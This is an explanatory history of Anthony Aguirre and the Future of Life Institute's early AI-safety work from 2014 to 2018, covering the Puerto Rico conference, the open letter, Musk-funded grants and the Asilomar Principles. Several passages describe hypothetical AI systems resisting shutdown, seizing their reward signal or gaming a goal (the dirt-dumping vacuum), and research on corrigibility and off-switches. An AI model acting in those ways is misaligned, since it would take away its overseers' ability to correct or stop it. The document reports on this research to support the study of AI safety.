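# Anthony Aguirre and the founding and early AI work of the Future of Life Institute, 2014 to 2018

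## How did Aguirre come to co-found the Future of Life Institute, and what did its first conference achieve?

Anthony Aguirre is a theoretical cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). FLI's first AI projects were a private conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter, both in January 2015. A research grant programme followed, with Elon Musk as its main donor, and then in 2017 the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for AI research and use. Aguirre is now FLI's president and chief executive, and his co-founder Max Tegmark is its chair, according to the institute's *Our people*. Tegmark was president in 2015, and his name appears considerably more often than Aguirre's in that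 year's documents.

Many of the founders' worries concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn, reason, plan and act across most of the tasks people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The existential risk they feared was that AGI might lead to superintelligence soon afterwards, and that people might be unable to control it.

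### From cosmology to a nonprofit

Aguirre, born in 1973, received his doctorate in astronomy from Harvard in 2000 with a thesis on dust and metals between the galaxies, and went on to work on galaxy formation, cosmic inflation and the arrow of time. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was an old collaborator. In 2005 the two founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which makes grants for research on the foundations of physics and cosmology and runs essay contests for the public. The John Templeton Foundation provided its $6.2 million in seed money. By 2014 both men had years of experience running a small science funder, and FLI became one too within about a year of its launch.

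The other three founders each have an entry in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of biographies for the Puerto Rico conference. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had money and connections. He had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, and he gave to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the older groups that studied dangers from advanced AI. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, and Meia Chita-Tegmark studied developmental psychology at Boston University. Tegmark had a public following and a new popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*. While touring with it, he and Chita-Tegmark visited MIRI, where he said he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help. Aguirre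 had experience from the physics institute and liked public outreach. None of the five was an established AI researcher, which partly explains why they began by inviting people who were.

Aguirre described his motive in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast. He, Tegmark and a few others had started to think about the long-term future and how anyone could steer transformative technologies in a better direction. He said AI was only beginning to work then, and AGI was "clearly decades away, if not centuries in some people's opinion". He remembered the subject as theoretical and "pleasantly abstract", though the group felt that AGI was coming. He started the forecasting site Metaculus in the same period, partly to serve FLI.

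People around FLI wrote much the same thing at the time. Their accounts are a useful check, because he was recalling events from ten years earlier and now campaigns for a halt to AGI development, so he might be exaggerating how remote it all seemed. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on FLI's website, CSER's executive director Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that most experts and surveys put human-level AI "decades away at least", and possibly centuries, and he thought humanity would need the time.

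Some reference works date FLI's founding to March 2014, while the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives May 2014, the month of its launch event at MIT. The earlier date may refer to the organisation's formation and the later one to its public debut, but nobody seems to have said so explicitly. The actor Alan Alda chaired the launch, a panel discussion, and the Future of Life Institute (2014) posted an account of it on 24 May. According to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), Tallinn sat on the panel with the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Andrew McAfee, who studies the economic effects of technology. They discussed personal genetics as well as AI. FLI's stated mission was similarly broad: to support "research and initiatives for safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions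 of the future".

FLI relied on volunteers. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, still described it as "volunteer-run" in January 2015, when Musk had already promised it $10 million. The founders planned to do less research and more outreach than the Oxford and Cambridge groups, and they counted on being close to Harvard and MIT, although Aguirre was a professor on the other side of the country.

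### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came. Tallinn, FLI and CSER supplied the money and organisational support. The organisers kept the press out and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Several speakers later let FLI post their slides, but there is no public record of the discussions, so the meeting's achievements can only be judged by what came out of it.

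The programme, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) reproduces, had four themes, with a session of three hours for each:

- **Economics.** McAfee, James Manyika of McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford spoke on how to reap the gains from AI while limiting harm to the labour market.
- **Human-level AI, "how and when".** The speakers were Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought a year earlier, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon.
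- **The "intelligence explosion": "science or fiction?"** The phrase refers to a rapid, sustained process in which machines improve themselves until they far outstrip people.
- **Law and ethics.** This session took in liability for self-driving cars, military systems and criminal uses of AI.

The speakers on Sunday morning were to discuss only whether and when human-level AI would arrive. The organisers kept the more awkward questions of what would happen then, and whether machines would have goals, for the intelligence explosion session that afternoon. The afternoon speakers were Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014; Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell; Tallinn; and Musk. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had written in 1993 that superhuman AI would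 end "the human era", and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.

The conference's main novelty was its guest list. All three founders of DeepMind came. Google sent its general counsel, Kent Walker, as well as researchers including Ilya Sutskever and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. The academics included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They spent a long weekend with people from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, whose subject most AI researchers had not yet taken up. The schedule included more than two hours each afternoon for "free play" and breakout sessions on the beach. Aguirre told Filan that FLI had brought academics, industry and nonprofits together before they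 were talking to each other, and that it was still possible then to get the heads of the labs into a room "smiling and agreeing with each other". Aguirre was praising his own event, but the guest list supports at least his first claim.

The conference page lists Aguirre as one of seven local organisers, with Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna, János Kramár, Richard Mallah, Tegmark and Susan Young. He was not on the scientific organising committee, whose eleven members were the three DeepMind founders, Russell, Selman, Tegmark and five others. Only Tegmark was on both lists. The programme lists no talk by Aguirre and does not name him on any panel. He took the group photograph, and somebody later edited him into it.

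### The open letter and the research agenda

FLI circulated a draft open letter among the participants and released it a few days after they went home. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories on 11 January. The number later passed 8,000, and the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which has the full text, now shows 11,251. (The page also carries a date in October 2015, probably because FLI rebuilt its website that month.)

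The letter is four paragraphs long. Its signatories observed that AI research was making steady progress, that the benefits could be huge, and that an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to slow down or refrain from building anything, and they did not ask governments for rules. They described what might go wrong as "potential pitfalls" and did not use the words "risk", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

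The detail is in an attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute drafted it, with major input from Kramár and Mallah. Aguirre was one of seventeen people they thanked for feedback.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark began with short-term questions. Some were economic (which jobs will machines take over, and in what order?) and some legal. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, they remarked, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits in place of 20,000 thank-you notes. For computer scientists they set out four problems:

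- **Verification** is proving that a system has certain formal properties: "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity** is making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do something unwanted: "Did I build the right system?"
- **Security** is protection against deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- **Control** is keeping meaningful human control once the system is running, so that people can still fix what they got wrong.

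The difference between the first two matters most. In the paper, a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can be harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Further proofs would not catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

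The long-term agenda applies the same four headings to systems that surpass people in most cognitive tasks. The authors argued that the chance of such systems being built was not negligible, though they did not claim that they were near or even likely. They thought this chance justified a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They added that confident denials have a poor record, citing Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

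Under verification, they asked how anyone could vouch for a system that rewrites itself, since Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from certifying, in the obvious way, other systems as strong as itself. Under validity, they discussed value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Writing the values down is hardly a solution. Nobody can translate even the law literally into a mathematical goal, and the result would be a bad goal anyway, because legislators count on people to interpret the law sensibly. Rewarding good behaviour could also fail, since a capable enough system may seize control of the reward signal. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do, as one approach. The security research would include "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts.

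Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe usually start with the problem of control. A system that picks the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. It has a similar reason to gather resources. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" called for work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction or shutdown. It discussed superintelligence as a separate subject only at the very end, through quotations from others. It quoted a 2008–09 AAAI panel that had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but favoured more research on it. The paper's starkest line, that superintelligences out of step with human wishes "would threaten humanity", came from a paper that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote for a Stanford study.

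### What the mild wording gained and cost

The letter's mild wording helped it attract signatures. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind signed, as did Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Horvitz, and Jen-Hsun Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The most famous signatories were Stephen Hawking, Musk and Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the press was maligning his field with one-sided talk of danger. Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between those camps.

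In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had thought about safety before the conference, and that by its end "essentially everyone had signed" the letter. That may well be true of the attendees, but it is weaker evidence that they changed their minds than it seems. A researcher could sign without believing that AI would ever threaten anyone, and Etzioni is the clearest example. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a blog post from that May, quoted him as calling the "popular dystopian vision of AI" wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". He later published an article denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat at all. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied to that article, and both sides could cite the letter in support.

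Some of the people behind the open letter had been far blunter in a 2014 newspaper article, in which Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek warned that AI's "long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), from its AI institute, quoted that article at length and then called the open letter, which all four had signed, "rather modest". The comparison is fair, because anyone who read only the letter would not have learned what Russell and Tegmark, two of the three people who wrote its research agenda, feared.

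The soft language did not protect FLI from being misread. Reporters turned to Musk and Hawking for the warnings of doom that were missing from the text. *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in Popular Science, attacked "willfully ignorant journalists" for turning a call for research into a prophecy. In December Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, also accused the movement of "Luddite-induced paranoia". In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) found it bizarre to hear AI researchers described as AI's detractors. The charge evidently bothered them, because Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added a passage to "vigorously contest" the label "anti-AI" when they published the research agenda in *AI Magazine* as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

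On balance, the trade-off seems reasonable given what FLI wanted in January 2015, which was to make safety a respectable research topic and get work on it started. People can fund and carry out research without agreeing on the odds of disaster, and Musk's donation came within days of the letter. The drawback was that the signatures could not serve as evidence of what the field believed about existential risk, though it was tempting to use them that way.

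### Did the conference lead to OpenAI?

In December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference, a group of investors and engineers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named Musk and Sam Altman among the backers and Sutskever among the engineers. Musk and Sutskever had both attended the conference and signed the letter. Sutskever also spoke at an FLI dinner in San Francisco that June, according to Conn. The conference may have influenced OpenAI's founding, but these connections don't establish that it did.

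The evidence for the line is weak. Altman is not named in the caption of the conference photograph or in the booklet of biographies. In a review of the year that FLI published less than three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Conn credits FLI with many things but does not mention OpenAI. Musk's email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI later made public, is about whether the new body should be a nonprofit.

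Musk gave a different account under oath in his 2026 court case against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. He dated the meeting with Page that crystallised his worries to 2015. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called this an "oft-told story" and reported that Musk claimed to have talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", including President Obama. A litigant's account of his own motives deserves some caution, and a quarrel with Page does not rule out other influences. Still, the reports of his testimony trace OpenAI's founding to Page rather than to FLI's Puerto Rico conference. The documents show that two of OpenAI's founders attended the conference, but not that it contributed to the founding.

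## How were Musk's $10 million turned into research grants?

Elon Musk announced his gift to FLI on 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. He gave the open letter as his reason, saying that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them. Siegel (2015) reposted the announcement on the robotics site Robohub as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. CSER (2015), which Musk also advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

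In a press statement quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet*, Aguirre argued that industry and government had finally invested enough to turn AI from a niche academic subject into the beginnings of a technology that might transform the world. But he said "relatively little funding" had been available to make sure that the change would be "a net positive one for humanity". The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, saw the same gap and became the second funder of FLI's programme. It described the programme as the first set of grants meant explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

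### From 300 applications to 37 grants

FLI issued its request for proposals, a public call for grant applications, before the end of January. The call, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered about $6 million of Musk's money in a first wave. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would fund small teams for up to three years, and centre grants of up to $1.5 million would establish research centres on AI policy. Applicants had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable, and reviewers would rate each proposal by its expected impact per dollar. Universities could take at most 15% for overheads.

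The call was much blunter than the open letter that had prompted the gift. FLI told applicants that people worried about humans being replaced "on the job market and perhaps altogether", and that superhuman AI might be the last big event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". It promised to prioritize research that would still matter if AI far exceeded its current abilities.

Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of a few hundred words, a rough budget and a CV. At the end of that month, Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 had applied, asking for about $100 million in total. FLI invited the strongest 75 or so to write full proposals of up to 15 pages (20 for centres) by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, a panel met in late June to decide the awards, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. The Silicon Valley Community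 Foundation held the money in a donor-advised fund and made the grants on FLI's advice.

Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million came to $7.186 million. About 12% of all applicants, and about half of those invited to the second stage, won grants, but the winners received only about 7% of the money that all applicants had requested. If the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had awarded the whole sum, the average grant would have been $194,000, or $158,000 without the $1.5 million centre at Oxford and Cambridge. The actual averages were probably lower. The grants listed in FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to only $6.7 million, although the report gives a total of $7.1 million. The listed grants average $181,000 with the centre and $145,000 without it. FLI's current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million. FLI has not explained the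 differences.

### Why $2 million a year was a problem

Musk required FLI to spend his $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. This suited three-year projects but penalised short ones, because all the projects would start at about the same time and most applicants wanted equal sums each year.

If the panel had spent $600,000 on one-year projects, it would have had $1.4 million left in the first year for three-year projects. Those projects would have taken another $1.4 million in each of the next two years, leaving $600,000 unused each year. The panel would have turned away good applicants in the first year and still finished with $1.2 million that it could not spend.

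Open Philanthropy's money came without this restriction, so it could pay for the short projects. Its programme officer Howie Lempel also asked applicants who had planned for one or two years whether they could spread the work over a longer period, and many agreed. Open Philanthropy had told FLI in May that it would give at least $1 million. At the June meeting, it set the exact figure at the amount needed to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. It later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it added its money. Some of those might still have been funded if the panel had trimmed the other grants.

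### What the grantees worked on

Three of the projects were on value learning, a family of methods that includes the inverse reinforcement learning suggested in the research agenda. Stuart Russell received $342,727, the largest grant apart from the centre's. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* among the results. In that paper, Russell and three colleagues treated value learning as a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both are trying to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it during the game.

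The same four researchers applied this idea to the problem of control in *The Off-Switch Game*, which is listed among the publications in the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). A robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to a person, *u*. It can act at once, which is worth the expected value E[*u*], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let the person decide. A person who knows *u* will allow the action if *u* is positive and switch the robot off if it is not, so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than the other two. For example, if *u* is equally likely to be +10 or −10, acting at once is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 5. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, which was a goal of the January 2015 research agenda. This reason disappears if the robot is certain about *u*, and it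 weakens if the person makes mistakes.

Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work on inferring people's preferences when they make mistakes. Programs that infer preferences from choices usually rely on the assumption that people choose well. Such a program would infer from someone's procrastination that the person prefers not to get the work done. Evans and two colleagues included ignorance and inconsistency in the model of the person, so that the program could separate what someone wants from what they do. Paul Christiano of Berkeley received $50,000 to study systems guided by a prediction of what a human operator would have done if consulted, though that prediction may be wrong. FLI's lists for 2016 and 2017 contain no paper under his grant.

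Thomas Dietterich received $200,000 for work on what he called "unknown unknowns". In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) quoted his explanation that early AI researchers studied chess and other small worlds where the program knew everything, and that from the 1980s they used probabilities to handle known uncertainties. Dietterich wanted systems that would behave cautiously when they met something their designers had not anticipated. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the most useful of those that remained, asking people for help where necessary. His team's 2016 paper dealt with an early step, the theory of how many examples a program needs before it can recognise that something is unusual.

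The Oxford-Cambridge centre, under Nick Bostrom, was to combine technical work with policy. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. In an early result, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Stuart Armstrong of that institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind described how to prevent a system trained with rewards from learning to avoid human interruptions.

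Some winners had close ties to FLI. Russell and Francesca Rossi, who received the two largest project grants, sat on its scientific advisory board, and Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, the Cambridge half of the new centre. Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality. FLI did not explain in its published rules for the round how it handled conflicts of interest.

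### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy published a long account of the process in 2015 and said it was "very happy with the outcome". It praised FLI for organising the conference quickly and attracting an impressive group, for drawing many good proposals on an unusual topic at short notice, and for choosing a strong panel. It liked the variety of the winning projects and found that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety.

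Its complaints, which it called minor, were more specific:

- **Overstated quality.** After the first round FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were very good. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. It attributed this to FLI's double role. As a partner FLI had reason to point out weaknesses, but as a fundraiser it had reason to present the proposals favourably.
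- **Rushed schedules.** The timetable was compressed, and FLI had planned too little in advance and taken too little advice from people who had run such competitions in AI. Some applicants did not know which research was eligible, or whether to negotiate the 15% overhead cap with their universities.
- **Pressure towards small budgets.** FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Several considered withdrawing, since a long application for a small sum was hardly worth the trouble.
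- **Thin coverage of deep learning.** Some strong proposals from leading institutions did disappear between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget pressure was part of the reason, and that it helped explain why deep learning and other cutting-edge subjects were scarce among the winners.

Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the usual minimum in the original call. The research group AI Impacts got $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this to cover a part-time researcher for about a year. Only one of the 37 grant titles, Fuxin Li's "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", mentions deep networks. In hindsight, that was the programme's most serious weakness, because developers later built nearly all the most capable AI systems with deep learning.

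Open Philanthropy also thought it risky for FLI to rely entirely on volunteers. Open Philanthropy took the blame for a misunderstanding over the press release. FLI's staff reviewed the account before publication, which may have softened the criticism but also suggests they did not dispute the facts. Open Philanthropy later listed general support grants to FLI of between $100,000 and $250,000 in every year from 2017 to 2020.

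Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers at the time. He helped Lempel assess the first-round applications and joined FLI's review panel. He argued for advancing eleven proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

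### The 2018 round and the rest of the money

FLI announced a second competition in December 2017, this time only for work on AGI. In its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), FLI explained that AI safety had grown considerably since the first round, with new institutions, research groups and possible funders, but that most of them concentrated on nearer-term problems. Applicants had more than nine weeks to prepare a first proposal, compared with about six in 2015. FLI also warned researchers against "fishing for money" by relabelling work they were already doing.

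In July 2018 it awarded $2 million to ten projects, all from Musk's gift. The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on the governance of AI and to Marcus Hutter's mathematical work on controlling a very general kind of AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study how to give competing developers an incentive to keep safety agreements. Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford won grants for a second time. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) has the number of applicants and the amount they requested, and competition was stiffer than in 2015:

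| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 300 | 181 |
| Money requested | $100–105 million | $47 million |
| Grants awarded | 37 | 10 |
| Total of listed grants | $6.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Share of applicants funded | 12% | 6% |
| Share of requested money granted | 6–7% | 4% |
| Average grant | $181,000 | $200,000 |

The two rounds account for $8 million of Musk's $10 million. In July 2015 FLI planned to put the remaining $4 million into whichever areas proved most promising, and the second round used half of that. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, wrote that both rounds were part of the sum Musk had "pledged", but did not mention the last $2 million. FLI's annual reports do not itemise it either. The percentages in those reports imply that FLI spent roughly $8.2 million on AI research projects from 2015 to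 2018, including Open Philanthropy's contribution, so the last $2 million had probably not gone into research grants by then. FLI may have kept it for later or used it for something else, or Musk may never have paid it.

### Did the grants change the field?

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the first round by the end of 2016, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Krakovna was still using the figure of "over 40 papers" in July 2018, although FLI had reported another 33 for 2017. The paper counts are rough, because FLI's list for 2016 includes a technical report and a working paper, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appears in the lists for both years. Some entries also have little to do with AI safety as most people would understand it. One entry under Russell's grant is a review article on mental effort in people, which may fit the half of the project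 on how to allocate thinking time.

Open Philanthropy published a second evaluation a year and a half into the projects. It judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. It might have funded nine others itself, and doubted that they would have happened without FLI. It was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, and it thought that eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. Of the about eight projects that would have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy's own money, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It had also become more worried about researchers who describe their usual work as safety research.

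These were tentative judgements by an interested party. The evaluation relied heavily on the opinions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy and had not examined the projects in depth. Still, if he was right, about a third of the grants paid for promising work that probably would not have happened otherwise.

The grants' effect on the wider field is harder to establish. Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include language similar to FLI's in one of its calls, but an official there had contacted him partly because of the open letter, so the grants may have played no part. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether a Pentagon programme on explainable AI was connected to the grants, but had no evidence that it was. AI safety did expand after 2015, as FLI said, but OpenAI's launch and rapid progress in AI could explain much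 of that. Comparing the grantees with the 260 or so unsuccessful applicants would help to show what difference the money made, but nobody seems to have tried.

The clearest effect was on who worked on AI safety. Dietterich was president of the AAAI, Manuela Veloso was a past president, and Rossi was president of the field's leading international conference. All three took grants for safety research and publicly praised the programme, a greater commitment than signing the letter.

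### Aguirre's part in the programme

Aguirre made the January 2015 statement supporting the programme, and he spoke for FLI again when it announced the second round. He argued then that safety research had to be ready because AI might advance very quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, a version of the July 2015 announcement, also lists him as one of six contacts.

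No document shows what Aguirre did in between. Tegmark reported on the applications and wrote the president's messages in the annual reports, while Open Philanthropy's accounts of the process name Dewey, Lempel and Amodei but not Aguirre. FLI kept its outside reviewers anonymous, and its request for proposals names no author. But FLI said its unpaid board and volunteers handled most of the administration, so Aguirre may well have done some of it. His experience at the Foundational Questions Institute would have been useful for a competition FLI had to organise in less than six months.

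## How were the Asilomar AI Principles written, and did they bind anyone?

FLI held its second AI conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where molecular biologists had drawn up safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975. The meeting was about twice as large as the first, held in Puerto Rico in 2015. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists some 155 attendees. FLI's grant winners presented their work at a two-day workshop before the main conference, which ran from 5 to 8 January. The sessions covered many of the same topics as in 2015, from jobs to superintelligence, but this time the organisers wanted to finish with a list of principles that nearly everyone there supported.

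Aguirre was one of nine local organisers and again did not sit on the scientific committee. Unlike in Puerto Rico, he was on the programme, as one of three panellists who discussed prediction at the workshop. FLI credits its organisers as a group with drafting the principles, so his contribution to the wording is unknown.

### Drafting and voting

The organisers described their procedure in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017):

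1. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They distilled the list into draft principles, looking for overlaps and simplifying where they could.
3. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily in response.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They added several principles, improved others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
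5. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version, and kept only what at least 90% of them supported.

Twenty-three principles made the final list. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, told Conn (2017) in *Patrick Lin Interview* that he thought of the result as "something like a meta-analysis". Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had published their own principles, and Lin signed FLI's list because it consolidated such efforts instead of adding another.

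The 90% threshold was demanding for any single principle, since sixteen objectors could block a wording if all 155 people answered. It was much less demanding for the list as a whole, because a different tenth of the attendees could have objected to each principle. In that case, ten principles would be enough for everyone present to have rejected at least one. FLI's account omits how many people answered and which wordings failed, so outsiders can't tell how close the attendees came to endorsing the whole list.

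A rule like this favours broad wording. When Gizmodo suggested to Aguirre in 2017 that "beneficial intelligence", the goal in principle 1, was vague, he replied, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as making them "better, stronger, and faster". In testimony to the Vermont legislature in 2021, he said the consensus arose partly because many of the principles were almost self-evidently desirable. That is a fair explanation, but it means the high level of agreement is weak evidence of agreement on anything difficult.

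### What the principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains the full text of the 23 principles, which are divided into three groups. Principles 1 to 5 cover the goals, funding and culture of research, and relations between researchers and policymakers. Principles 6 to 18 cover ethics and values, including safety, privacy and sharing the wealth that AI creates. In principle 18, the attendees opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which was also the subject of FLI's 2015 open letter. Principles 19 to 23 cover longer-term issues.

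The longer-term principles would have been out of place in the open letter of January 2015, whose drafters had avoided the words "risk" and "superintelligence". Two years later, at least 90% of a room of prominent AI researchers accepted a text that included both "catastrophic or existential risks" and "superintelligence". Even allowing for who was invited, this was a considerable change in what such researchers would publicly support.

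Principle 5, race avoidance, is one of the seven that bear most directly on advanced AI. Under it, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". As in other industries, a company that spends six months on testing may lose its market to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to skimp even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Cooperation is a way to avoid this, but the attendees did not specify what the standards should be or how rivals should agree on them. Lin doubted that it would be easy. Doctors and architects have licences, required training and professional codes, he told Conn, whereas anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer, and AI was a "Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities".

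Under Principle 10, on value alignment, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that people can be assured the systems' goals and behaviour will match human values for as long as they operate. "Assured" sets a high standard, since good behaviour in tests would not be enough. Anca Dragan of Berkeley explained in the Future of Life Institute's account that the danger is that robots will "try to optimize whatever we tell them to do", not that they will revolt. Francesca Rossi wanted to extend the principle to systems that only advise people. Lin made the more basic complaint that people at the conference talked a great deal about aligning AI with human values and very little about what those values are, even though a system perfectly aligned with bad values would be a terrible weapon.

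Under principle 17, Non-subversion, people who control highly advanced AI systems should use the power this gives them to respect and improve, rather than subvert, the "social and civic processes on which the ...". A government that used AI to silence its opponents would violate this principle even if the AI did exactly what it was told.

Under principle 19, capability caution, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus on them. Gizmodo interpreted this as a warning never to underestimate AI, but the principle only rules out confident claims that AI will stop at some level. It doesn't imply that AI will go far beyond people. Principle 20, importance, is a stronger claim that advanced AI might transform life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources.

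Principle 21 applies the same idea to risks, which should receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is usually the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Lin illustrated a difficulty with this using a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss would be 75 lives, which would justify only modest precautions. But if the catastrophe also prevented trillions of future people from being born, the expected loss would be tens of thousands of lives or more, and the answer would depend mainly on how many future people one chose to count. Lin agreed with the principle in general but wanted a definition of "commensurate".

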